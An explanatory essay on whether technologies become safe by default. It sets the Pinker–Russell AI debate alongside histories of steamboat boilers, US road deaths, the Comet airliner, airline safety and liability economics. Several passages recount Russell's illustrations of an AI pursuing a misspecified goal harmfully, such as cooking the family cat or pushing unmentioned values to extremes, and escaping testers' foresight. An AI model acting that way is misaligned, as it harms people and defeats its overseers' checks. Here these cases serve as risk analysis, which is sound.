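# Are technologies safe by default, or does safety take deliberate effort?

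## What does "safe by default" mean, and who disagrees about it?

A technology is *safe by default* if it becomes acceptably safe without anyone making a special effort for that technology. The phrase appears mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reports on conversations with five researchers who were fairly optimistic about how advanced AI would turn out. The same question applies to other technologies. Boilers, cars and medicines all came into use with dangers that later generations reduced, and people disagree about what reduced them and whether it will work again for the next technology.

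Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written several books on human progress, thinks advanced societies already have what they need to make new technologies safe. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, thinks people have to work for safety every time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thinks Pinker is wrong to be this confident about AI, and the two debated it at length on a podcast in 2020. A fair amount of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "default."

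### Hazards, risks and safeguards

Take a pressure cooker. The steam under the lid is a *hazard*, something that can cause harm. The *risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its size, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

risk = probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one cooker in 100,000 bursts in a given year and that a burst causes 20,000 dollars' worth of injury. The risk is then 20 cents per cooker per year. A *safeguard* is a device, rule, procedure or organisation that people use to reduce a risk. The relief valve is one, and so is a national standard that requires manufacturers to fit it. Neither removes the hazard, because the cooker needs steam under pressure to cook quickly.

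Nobody objects to multiplying the probability of harm by its severity when the technology is a cooker. People disagree about doing so when the harm is enormous and nobody knows the probability, as in the case Pinker and Russell argued about.

### Three claims in one phrase

The *automatic reading* of "safe by default" is that technologies grow safer as they mature even if nobody aims at safety. On this view, cookers burst less often because manufacturers wanted stronger metal and tighter seals for some other reason, such as a longer-lasting product, and safety was a side effect. A mature technology that stayed just as dangerous until somebody set out to fix it would count against this, as would one that grew more dangerous as it developed. Railways in the mid-nineteenth century are an example of the second kind. According to Utne Reader's *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough*, which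 draws on the historian John K. Brown, builders generally made iron truss bridges just strong enough for the trains of the day. As trains improved, the railroads moved to heavier and heavier rolling stock, and a bridge that had been strong enough could become too weak within as little as a decade. Somebody had to strengthen or replace the old bridges before one of them gave way. A single example can't refute a claim about a general tendency, but this one shows how progress in one respect can use up the safety margin in another.

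The *market reading* is that producers supply enough safety because buyers, insurers and courts make safety profitable. A company whose cookers burst loses customers and lawsuits. Russell himself said something close to this in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). He imagined a household robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the cat for the hungry children, and said that one or two such episodes would stop people buying robots at all, so companies have a "huge economic incentive to get it right". A product that stayed profitable and harmful while buyers, insurers and courts were all free to act would refute the market reading. Such a product is most likely where there is an *external cost*, a harm that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. Fossil fuels are the obvious candidate. Pinker said in the 2020 debate that "no one has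 had to pay for the external damage they do", so he doesn't hold the market reading, at least not without exceptions.

The *institutional reading* is that we can rely on existing laws, norms and engineering practice to make new technologies safe. For example, a new kind of cooker might arrive in a country that already has rules for pressure vessels, hospitals that record burns, and engineers who routinely fit relief valves. Safety still takes effort on this reading, but it counts as the "default" because these people would make that effort anyway.

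The institutional reading is also the hardest of the three to test. A counterexample would be a society with such institutions working, where a new technology still did serious damage for years before anyone responded. It is less clear what to conclude if the institutions responded only because a few people made an unusual amount of noise. Journalists, trade unions and worried scientists are arguably part of how an open society works. But if they all count as institutions, then every successful campaign supports the institutional reading, and no history could count as evidence against it. To be meaningful, the reading has to mean that the response would have come before the damage grew unacceptable, and without people treating the technology as an exceptional danger.

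### Pinker's case

Pinker gives the fullest short statement of the optimistic view in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Wiener thought of a society as a feedback system in which laws, customs, media and public forums carry information about how people are faring back to decision-makers, who can then correct course. Wiener also warned about machines that would learn to make decisions nobody had wanted. Pinker thinks this warning conflicts with Wiener's view of society, because a society with good feedback will notice when a machine is hurting people and act. He argues that those who predict technological disaster today ignore or badly underrate that capacity.

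His first illustration is surveillance. He argues that technology doesn't drive repression, because Western societies haven't grown steadily less free as their equipment improved, and the most advanced countries aren't the most repressive today. The autos-da-fé took place when people wrote with quills, while rich democracies have long been able to put a monitored camera in every bar and bedroom and haven't done it. He concludes that nearly all the variation in freedom of thought comes from norms and institutions. This is a decent argument against technological determinism, but it bears less directly on accidents, where nobody intends the harm. He has a separate argument for those.

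Pinker writes that around 1900, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation in factories, homes and transport. Over the next century, he says, people came to value human life more, so governments and engineers used accident statistics to bring in countless regulations, devices and design changes. He says these cut fatalities by more than 95 percent, often 99, from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. He calls the habit behind these changes a *culture of safety*, roughly the shared practice of looking for possible failures, reporting them and correcting them. He even cites its excesses as evidence, such as the rule against using a mobile phone near a petrol pump.

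A fall of that size fits any of the three readings, but the causes Pinker names show which one he holds. He credits regulation, engineering, and a change in what people would put up with, none of which is a technology becoming safer by itself. Critics who take him to believe in automatic safety are misreading him. In the passage on surveillance, he adds that he isn't claiming "political freedom takes care of itself". In *Enlightenment Wars*, his 2019 answer to critics of his book *Enlightenment Now*, he rejects the idea of progress as a "mysterious force", describes it as the result of people solving problems, and says that the future depends entirely on what we do now. He doesn't promise that things will end well, either. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science adaptation from the same book, he grants that nobody can rule out a cataclysm and names nuclear war and climate change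 as serious, unsolved problems.

Pinker applies this general view to AI, which he says is "like any other technology" once we put aside fantasies of omniscient machines. In his account, engineers develop it in increments, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before they put it to use, and keep adjusting it. He finds the frightening stories self-refuting, such as the one in which a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. For such stories to come true, designers would have to be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and the machine would have to be clever enough to rewire brains but unable to understand what people meant by their instructions.

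The mechanism that Pinker credits for the fall in accidents relied on accident statistics, so accidents had to happen first. Factories maimed people, officials counted the injuries, and engineers altered the machines. That works well when accidents are small and frequent, but badly for *irreversible harm*, which can't be undone by withdrawing the technology. For that sort of harm, his argument depends entirely on testing beforehand and on his advice not to build a malevolent, tamper-proof Doomsday Computer.

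### Crawford's premise

Crawford's essay "Towards a philosophy of safety", published with Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?* in September 2022, rejects the idea that safety comes by default. He writes that safety is "not automatic, in any context" and that people have to seek it and engineer for it, against both natural dangers and those they create. He concludes that standing still isn't safe either.

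But this contradicts Pinker's essay less than it seems to. Crawford also thinks the past two centuries made life much safer, and his list of causes (valves and smoke alarms, but also standards, training, law, incident reporting and insurance) would fit in Pinker's essay. His sentence is a good objection to the automatic reading but not to the institutional one, because Pinker agrees that somebody has to do the work.

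Crawford and Pinker disagree more about future safety than about past safety. Crawford observes that much past safety work was reactive, with people finding out what had gone wrong only after others had died. He thinks this approach will work less and less well as technologies gain the power to do more damage at once, so we need to anticipate more. He knows this is hard, since nobody at first suspected that X-rays, which people can't see or feel, were dangerous. He also welcomes the early discussion of AI risk as a break with past carelessness, while Pinker regards much of it as a waste of clever people.

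Crawford pointed to the heavy testing that new products, such as drugs, now go through before sale. One reader of his essay replied that this holds for technologies in a class that has already caused trouble. New drugs get trials because old drugs hurt people. Social media belonged to no such class and, by the reader's account, reached the public without much testing. The objection bears on Pinker's view too. If that pattern is general, the institutional reading is weak for the first technology of its kind, even if it is sound for later ones.

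Many people who work on AI safety would agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) introduces a study based on 17 interviews with experts in the field. Its companion piece, *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*, reports that some of them wanted to spread a safety culture among developers because people largely ignore the safety of a new technology by default. One of them was thinking of early aeroplanes. These experts chose their jobs because they were worried, so their opinion should count for about as much as the optimism of Bergal's five, whom she and her colleagues picked for being optimistic.

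### What a culture of safety consists of

Russell's reply to Pinker is more pointed than Crawford's, because he accepts the culture of safety and claims to be practising it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Pinker argued that engineers don't need warnings against absurd designs. Russell answered with an example from the nuclear industry, where someone reviewing a reactor design asks what happens if the molten sodium in the pipes meets the water on the turbine side, and the reactor is designed differently because the result would be a massive explosion. He said the culture of safety that Pinker admires "consist[s] exactly of this". He added that expecting the benefit while dismissing the people who identify the failures is closer to the behaviour of the party committee at Chernobyl,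 which kept asserting that nothing bad was happening.

This seems right, though incomplete, and it is a problem for the comfortable version of the institutional reading, which relies on people who raise alarms to help keep technology safe but also tells them they aren't needed. Pinker answers that a safety culture also has to reject bad alarms, and I will later discuss the ones he wants rejected.

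Pinker also relied on testing, and Russell responded with the example of Intel's Pentium chip. By his account, Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a circuitry fault that gave wrong results in some cases. Arithmetic is about as well defined as a task can be. With a powerful AI system, engineers would need to check the system together with the world it acts in, so a full test would have to simulate the world and every way the system might use it. A system more capable than its testers will also find courses of action they never imagined and so never tested. Russell would still run the tests, but he doesn't think passing them should reassure anyone much. However, he also said that chip designers have become more willing to use mathematical proof of correctness, partly because of the Pentium error. That supports Pinker's point about the culture of safety,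 although the change came only after a failure.

Pinker responded in the Future of Life Institute debate that the same complexity should also limit the machine. If people and the physical world are too unpredictable for testers to cover, they are too unpredictable for a machine to master, and it would have to learn by running experiments in real time. But a system can do a lot of damage without mastering anything. Russell's example was the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which are very simple and which billions of people use. He recalled telling Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, that optimising for clicks had been a mistaken objective in a powerful system. LeCun replied that Facebook had dropped it years earlier and, when Russell asked why, said it was the incorrect objective. Both sides can cite this as evidence, because Facebook corrected the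 mistake, but only after deploying it on a global scale.

### Bridges that don't fall down

Both men use the same remark of Russell's to support their positions. In the version Pinker quotes in Popular Science, civil engineers have no separate name for "building bridges that don't fall down", because to them that is just what building bridges is. Pinker concludes that safety is part of competence. He said in the debate that an AI system that avoids idiotic side effects is simply AI that works, "not AI with extra safeguards". In his view, engineers therefore need no special movement to remind them about safety.

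Russell's own position suggests a different reading of the sentence. In 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that his field should aim for AI that is provably aligned with human values, and he had just drafted an open letter asking researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful. On that view, civil engineers have made keeping bridges up part of their job, and AI researchers should follow their example but have not yet done so. Adam Gleave, one of the optimists Bergal interviewed, made a similar comparison. He said that some other engineering disciplines care more about reliability, so he trusts them more to get it right by default.

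The history of bridges favours Russell's use of the line, since calling the work "building bridges" hasn't always kept them from collapsing. A New York Review of Books article on the work of the engineer Henry Petroski describes the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907, and the Silver Bridge in West Virginia, which collapsed in 1967. Pinker could fairly reply that bridges are very safe today, and that their builders made them so without a theory of how bridges might wipe out humanity.

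### Far-fetched scenarios and the worry budget

He told Russell that he supported anticipating failures, and conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. But he thought some imagined failures, such as curing cancer by giving everybody tumours or making people happy with a compulsory drip of antidepressants, were so far from anything an engineer would build that discussing them adds nothing to safety. In a January 2019 email, he had objected that people first imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that we must have safeguards, when even his food processor has a safety guard.

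In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell defended the stories as illustrations of a general difficulty, not forecasts. He argued that however many goals designers give a system, the goals amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the designers will leave out things they care about, such as the colour of the sky, because they didn't think to mention them. A powerful optimiser will tend to push those things to an extreme if doing so helps it achieve the goals it was given. Adding more goals therefore shrinks the problem without removing it. Pinker never quite answered this argument. He kept returning to machines with a single goal, which Russell had already called a red herring.

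Pinker was stronger on the harm done by worrying. He argued that if every imaginable route to extinction deserves attention because the harm is practically infinite, then multiplying probability by harm no longer helps to rank dangers. His example was toxic killer gerbils, which have a probability above zero. Russell asked whether he would be so dismissive if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. That is a good answer because it ties the probability to what people are actually doing, though it doesn't supply a number. More broadly, Pinker said we are "misallocating our worry budget" by putting talent into exotic scenarios when climate change, pandemics and nuclear war need it more. He also thinks that dread of nuclear power has caused deaths by keeping countries on coal and oil, which kill far more people. Russell concluded that the nuclear industry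 lost its future at Chernobyl by giving too little attention to risk. The two accounts are compatible. Together they describe institutions that were too lax before the accident and too frightened after it, and anyone who relies on institutions has to reckon with both failures.

### Whether the effort comes in time

Russell and Pinker disagreed much less by the end of the debate. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, and he expected people to respond by fixing the problem or restricting further development. That is close to the institutional reading, but he did not accept that people would respond if nobody talked about the danger first. Pinker accepts that people must make an effort and thinks they ordinarily do. The two still disagree about whether people can be counted on to make that effort in time without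 special alarm.

Russell's doubts are mostly about timing. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The anecdote shows that a confident expert can quickly turn out to be wrong, but not that this usually happens. A conversation that Russell describes in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) is more troubling, if true. The head of an AI company, whom he doesn't name, told him that the companies are in an arms race that only government can stop, and that government won't act without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This is one executive's guess, reported secondhand, but it describes institutions that work only after the harm is done.

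The researchers in Bergal's interviews attributed their optimism largely to the pace of AI progress. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones. He also expected developers to learn from the failures instead of just patching over them. He would also worry if AI's abilities jumped suddenly. Bergal's impression was that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, expect both a sudden jump and developers who just patch over failures. Shah said that historical case studies of how people have dealt with new technologies were among the things that might change his mind about whether AI researchers would handle problems by default.

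## Did boilers, cars and aircraft become safer on their own?

Boilers, cars and aircraft all became much safer, but if people were deliberately trying to make them safer, that doesn't support the view that technologies become safer on their own. We therefore need to know whether deaths were already falling before people adopted a safeguard, and if so, why.

### Steamboats

In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had almost no information about engines or boilers, and the resolution died. Boilers kept exploding as steamboats spread quickly on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers.

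*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares the explosions on those rivers with the distance that passengers and crews travelled. Multiplying the paper's yearly rates by its mileage estimates gives the totals below. A person-mile is one person travelling one mile. The table leaves out 1830 because the mileage figures for that year repeat those for 1828, probably by mistake.

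| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Congress passed its first steamboat boiler law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. Before the first law, explosions per person-mile nearly halved, but deaths per person-mile rose. The fall in explosions per person-mile doesn't show that boilers became safer on their own, because boats were also getting bigger and fuller, and a boat carrying 200 people covers twice as many person-miles as the same boat carrying 100. Passengers care about their chance of dying, and that didn't improve until after 1838. Langlois and colleagues conclude that boiler safety rose steadily from the beginning, which fits their explosion figures much better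 than their death figures. However, there were only 17 explosions in the 1820s, so one bad accident changes the death rate a lot.

Some of the improvement in steamboat safety was probably automatic. The historian Louis Hunter credits anonymous mechanics who machined shafts more exactly, or changed a boiler's design so that cleaning it took three hours instead of six. These people mostly wanted the boat to run better. Other changes dealt with the danger more directly. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires going to save time, so the water level dropped and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. The "doctor" pump, which came into wide use shortly before 1852, kept the water flowing while the boat stood still.

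People on the rivers knew that boilers often exploded when they were low on water, but not why. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its team ran experiments between 1831 and 1836, some of which involved blowing up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a common theory that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

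The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people who worked on the boats knew about it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulations did. That's possible, but they didn't include the research in their statistical model. They found no significant break in the explosion rate at 1850, just after the larger printing.

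The 1838 Act followed the explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati, which killed 151 people. It required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and the boat owners paid them five dollars per inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued. The table still shows a large fall after 1838. Part of the reason is that Congress acted after an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows with or without a new law. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 280 people in 1838 and about 75 in 1839. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate stayed lower for years afterwards. According to Hunter, the western steamboat engine reached its fully developed form at the end of the 1830s, and this may have helped. The economists found no significant effect of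 the 1838 Act after allowing for the general trend, but with only 36 yearly figures they could easily have missed a modest one.

The 1852 Act was stricter. It set up a federal inspection service, made engineers and pilots get licences, required a safety valve locked against tampering, and capped working pressure. Every year, inspectors also had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would then leak or split without the violent release of steam. To estimate the Act's effect, Langlois and colleagues fitted this model:

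log(explosion rate) = a + b × year + c × log(age of fleet) + d × log(average load) + e × (1 from 1853 on, otherwise 0)

Their estimate of e is −1.05, which means the explosion rate was about 65 percent lower after the Act than the other terms would predict. The same model for deaths gives a fall of about 83 percent. They also projected the earlier trend forward, which gave about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860. There were actually 47. The gap shrank over time because ordinary improvement was bringing the projected rate down too. The doctor pump spread only shortly before the Act and may explain some of the fall, but the accident counts are stronger evidence for the 1852 inspections than for any other step taken on the rivers.

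Even the counts are uncertain. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act passed. That is about three times the number of deaths the western-river series implies for all of 1852. The entry may include boats on other waters, but a gap this large is a reason to distrust any exact number.

Factory boilers fell outside these laws. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a model code for all the states in 1914–15. A fall in explosions after 1915 wouldn't prove that the ASME code ended the era of boiler explosions, as engineers often say it did, because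 insurers had already been inspecting boilers for almost fifty years. The insurers' record is also hard to interpret, because owners who paid for inspections were probably more careful to begin with.

### American cars before and after 1966

*Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives US road-death figures going back to the start of the twentieth century. The figures for 2025 are estimates from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

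| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 172 | 0.75 | 22.9 |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.3 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.1 |
| 1936 | 36,126 | 252 | 14.3 |
| 1946 | 31,874 | 341 | 9.4 |
| 1956 | 37,965 | 628 | 6.1 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.5 |
| 1976 | 45,523 | 1,402 | 3.3 |
| 1996 | 42,065 | 2,484 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.1 |

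The newest official estimate, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is lower still, at a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The fair comparison is with the rate of 1.05 for the first half of 2025, not the full-year rate, because the second half of the year has usually been worse.

Driving became more dangerous before it became safer. The number of deaths per mile driven roughly doubled between 1904 and 1909, although the mileage figures for those years look like rough estimates. The rate then fell for decades. By 1966, when Congress passed the law that led to the first federal safety standards for new cars, it was already 77 percent below its 1921 level, so federal regulation can't explain the whole improvement. The rate has since fallen 80 percent from its 1966 level.

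But defenders of the Act can also cite the timing. The rate fell by about 35 percent in each of the two decades up to 1956, but by only 9 percent in the decade before the Act. It rose from 1961 to 1966, then fell by 41 percent in the ten years after the Act. Some of that fall had nothing to do with car design. Deaths dropped by 16 percent between 1973 and 1974 alone, when petrol was scarce and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Estimating what the car standards achieved therefore requires better methods than this before-and-after comparison.

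### What caused the early fall?

There are several plausible causes of the fall before 1966, and they probably worked together.

Better roads are one explanation for the fall in the death rate. Towns put up traffic lights, and highway departments straightened bends and separated opposing lanes. New roads can also lower the average death rate without making any old road safer. In a made-up example, ordinary roads have 10 deaths per 100 million miles and motorways have 2. If the share of driving on motorways rises from 10 to 50 percent, the average falls from 9.2 to 6, even though neither kind of road has become safer. This effect doesn't fit the American dates very well, because construction of the Interstate motorways began in 1956 and the death rate hardly fell over the next decade. One possible reason is that the large generation born after the Second World War began to drive in the early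 1960s, and young drivers crash more.

Driver licensing spread from state to state and may well have helped, but national figures don't isolate its effect because cars and roads were improving at the same time. A better test would compare states that introduced driving tests early with similar states that introduced them late.

Cars also got steel bodies, better brakes, tyres and headlamps, and windscreens less likely to shatter into sharp pieces. Some of these changes were for safety and others for comfort or speed. Good brakes help a driver stop, but they also make it easier to drive fast, so their net effect on safety isn't obvious.

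Medical care also improved, particularly through blood transfusion and antibiotics. This is the best example of automatic safety among the four, since doctors didn't develop antibiotics to make cars safer. Better care reduces deaths without preventing crashes. NHTSA still relies on medical care to save lives, and now supports programmes in which ambulance crews give blood before the patient reaches hospital.

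Some sudden changes fit none of these explanations. In 1938 Americans drove about as far as in 1937, but 18 percent fewer of them died on the roads. Nobody can replace a country's cars or rebuild its roads in a year. The US economy was in recession, and people may have made different kinds of trips. In 2020 Americans drove 11 percent less than the year before, but 7 percent more of them died on the roads. The cars and roads were practically the same as in 2019, so the most likely explanation is that people drove differently during the pandemic.

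The early fall is therefore weak evidence that driving became safer on its own. Driving did become much safer before federal car standards, but deliberate safeguards such as traffic lights and driving tests were already in use.

### Per mile, per person or in total

How safe cars have become depends on what one divides the deaths by. If people drive five times as far while deaths per mile fall by 80 percent, the total doesn't change:

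5 × 0.2 = 1

Between 1957 and 2025, US traffic deaths per mile driven fell by 81 percent, but the number of deaths barely changed. According to FHWA, 36,932 people died in 1957, when Americans drove 645 billion miles. For 2025, NHTSA estimates 36,640 deaths over about 3,324 billion miles. The population doubled over the same period, so deaths per person fell by half.

All these figures are correct. The rate per mile is useful for deciding whether to drive to work tomorrow. The total or the rate per person is better for judging how much harm cars do, because both include the harm from people driving more. Pinker writes that fatalities fell by more than 95 percent. On American roads, this holds only for deaths per mile, which were 95 percent lower in 2025 than in 1921. The total number of deaths nearly tripled between those years.

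### Other countries with similar cars

Road death rates fell much further in Japan than in the United States after 1970. If cars simply grew safer as the technology matured, countries with similar cars should have seen similar improvements. Between 1970 and 2007, deaths per kilometre travelled fell to about a sixth of their earlier level in Japan and a little over a quarter in the United States. Between 1970 and 2008, deaths per head fell to about a quarter in Japan and about half in the United States. Japan's figures for 1970 counted only people who died within a day of the accident, so if anything they understate its improvement.

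Better cars can't explain much of the difference between Japan and the United States, since Americans bought Toyotas and Hondas by the million. Japan had more room to improve in deaths per kilometre because it started with a worse rate, but it also improved faster in deaths per head, where it was already ahead in 1970. Other rich countries have also moved ahead of the United States. Their governments may have chosen better safeguards, or their people may drive more slowly and take the train more often. Either way, road safety depends on more than how mature cars are as a technology.

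### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet flights, and engineers modified the planes to address every cause they could think of. The flights resumed in March. In April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

The authorities then grounded the Comets, and investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a whole fuselage in a tank of water. They raised and lowered the pressure in the cabin to imitate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, counting those it had made in service, the cabin split open. The cause was metal fatigue, in which a small crack grows each time the metal comes under load until the part suddenly fails.

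Investigators traced the first break in the Comet wreck recovered near Elba to the roof, near an opening for a radio aerial. The passenger windows, which a popular story blames for being square, had rounded corners. The more general fault was that the stresses around openings in the cabin were higher than the designers had calculated.

De Havilland had put a section of cabin through well over 10,000 pressure cycles, and the section held. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to a much higher pressure to check its strength, which made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft that customers flew in. So a sensible test gave false reassurance, much as Intel's tests did in Russell's example. After two fatal accidents, manufacturers took the deliberate safety step of making fatigue tests on complete airframes a normal part of developing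 an airliner.

### Airline deaths since 1968

The best long series on airline safety comes from Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra, a former graduate student there. They measure deaths per passenger boarding. That suits aircraft better than deaths per mile, because accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so a long flight isn't proportionally more dangerous than a short one. ScienceBlog's *Airline Safety Continues to Improve, New MIT Study Shows* gives their worldwide results:

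| Years | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

A person who took one flight a day would fly for about 960 years, on average, before dying in an accident at the first of these rates, and about 37,500 years at the last. The risk has roughly halved every decade. Barnett compares this in MIT News to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power at regular intervals. The latest period even includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

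Unlike American road deaths, airline deaths have also fallen in total. According to the aviation data company Cirium, an average of about 137 passengers a year were killed in the five years to 2024, compared with 304 in the 2010s and 680 in the decade before that. Single years vary a lot because a few accidents account for most of the deaths. Broderick's *Aviation Safety Trends Improving Despite Challenging 2024* reports that the rate of fatal accidents doubled in 2024 while the rolling average kept improving. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing more than 60 people (Fortune, 2025). One such accident shouldn't change anyone's view of a fifty-year trend, though several in a row might.

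Chips improved at the pace of Moore's law because companies spent enormous sums on improving them, so comparing the trend to Moore's law doesn't imply that it is automatic. When Barnett published earlier results, he told MIT News that his paper didn't explain what caused the trend and that he would welcome research into the cause. He also said that the riskier countries were about as risky as the safest ones had been 40 to 50 years before. Airlines around the world buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so this gap counts against the idea that flying becomes safer on its own. Older aircraft may explain some of the gap, but training, maintenance, air traffic control and regulation also differ between countries.

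### Inferring causes from a falling curve

Death counts over time are better for ruling causes out than for confirming them. The figures above rule out the 1966 Act as the cause of the early fall in American road deaths, as well as the idea that cars get steadily safer whatever people do. They can't show which of several simultaneous changes saved the most lives. To find that out, researchers need physical evidence or a comparison, such as one between similar places that adopted a safeguard at different times. Investigators learned more about the cause of the Comet accidents by testing one fuselage in a water tank than they could have from years of accident counts.

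Choosing boilers, cars and aircraft as examples also makes past technologies look safer than they were. These three have long records because people still use them, partly because somebody made them safe enough. Passenger airships have no such record because airship travel ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36 people. The same selection happens within a technology. The first Comets carried no passengers after 1954, so they added no more deaths to the airline figures, and the average improved without those aircraft becoming safer.

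Abandoning a dangerous machine is a good way to become safer, so not every abandoned technology should count as a failure. But this worked for the Comet airliner because the deaths stopped when the flights did. Irreversible harm doesn't stop when people abandon the technology that caused it, and enough of it might leave nobody alive to measure whether the technology became safer.

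## When do buyers, insurers and courts make producers supply safety?

According to the market reading, companies will supply safety, even if they act only out of self-interest, when lost sales, higher premiums and damages would cost them more than prevention.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out much of this arithmetic. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, starts from the total cost of accidents to everyone, which is the cost of preventing them plus the harm from those that still happen:

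total cost = x + p(x) × h

Here x is what the producer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the size of the harm. A producer that had to pay for all the harm would choose the x that makes this total as small as possible. But many producers face a smaller bill:

producer's cost = x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

In this second formula, q is the chance that the victim sues and y is everything the producer owns, since nobody can collect more than that. If some victims don't sue, or if the harm exceeds what the producer owns, the producer will spend too little on care. For a single safeguard that a producer either fits or doesn't, the rule is simple. The producer fits it if

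share of the harm it bears × reduction in expected harm > cost of the safeguard

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a machine guard costs 100 dollars a unit and cuts the expected harm from 500 dollars to 50, a net gain of 350 dollars. A producer that bears all the harm will fit the guard. If nobody can sue and buyers perceive only a tenth of the risk, they will pay only 45 dollars more for a guarded machine, and the producer will leave the guard off. If buyers perceive no risk but a fifth of the victims can collect damages, the guard saves the producer 90 dollars, which is still less than it costs. The producer gains from fitting the guard only if it bears more than about 22 percent of the harm.

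However, weak courts and poorly informed buyers can sometimes together lead a producer to supply safety when neither would alone. If a fifth of victims collect damages, buyers are left with four-fifths of the harm. If they perceive a tenth of that, they will pay 36 dollars more for the guard. The producer also saves 90 dollars in court, and the combined 126 dollars is enough to make fitting the guard worthwhile.

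The example assumes *strict liability*, under which a producer pays for any harm its product causes. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), courts more often apply a *negligence* rule, under which someone who took reasonable care owes nothing. This makes the guard a little more attractive, because a producer that fits it owes nothing even for the accidents it doesn't prevent. The producer therefore saves a fifth of 500 dollars, which is exactly what the guard costs. But the victims bear the remaining 50 dollars of harm per machine, and because the price doesn't include that harm, the company sells too many machines. Similarly, a careful driver who isn't liable for the accidents that careful drivers still have will drive more than if she had to pay for them. This is one way deaths per mile can fall without total deaths falling much.

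Courts can also raise the award. If only a fifth of victims ever collect, Shavell says, awarding them five times the harm would restore the full incentive. But the court has to know how many victims never collect.

### Lawsuits or rules

Instead of making producers pay for harm afterwards, regulators can tell them beforehand what to do. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

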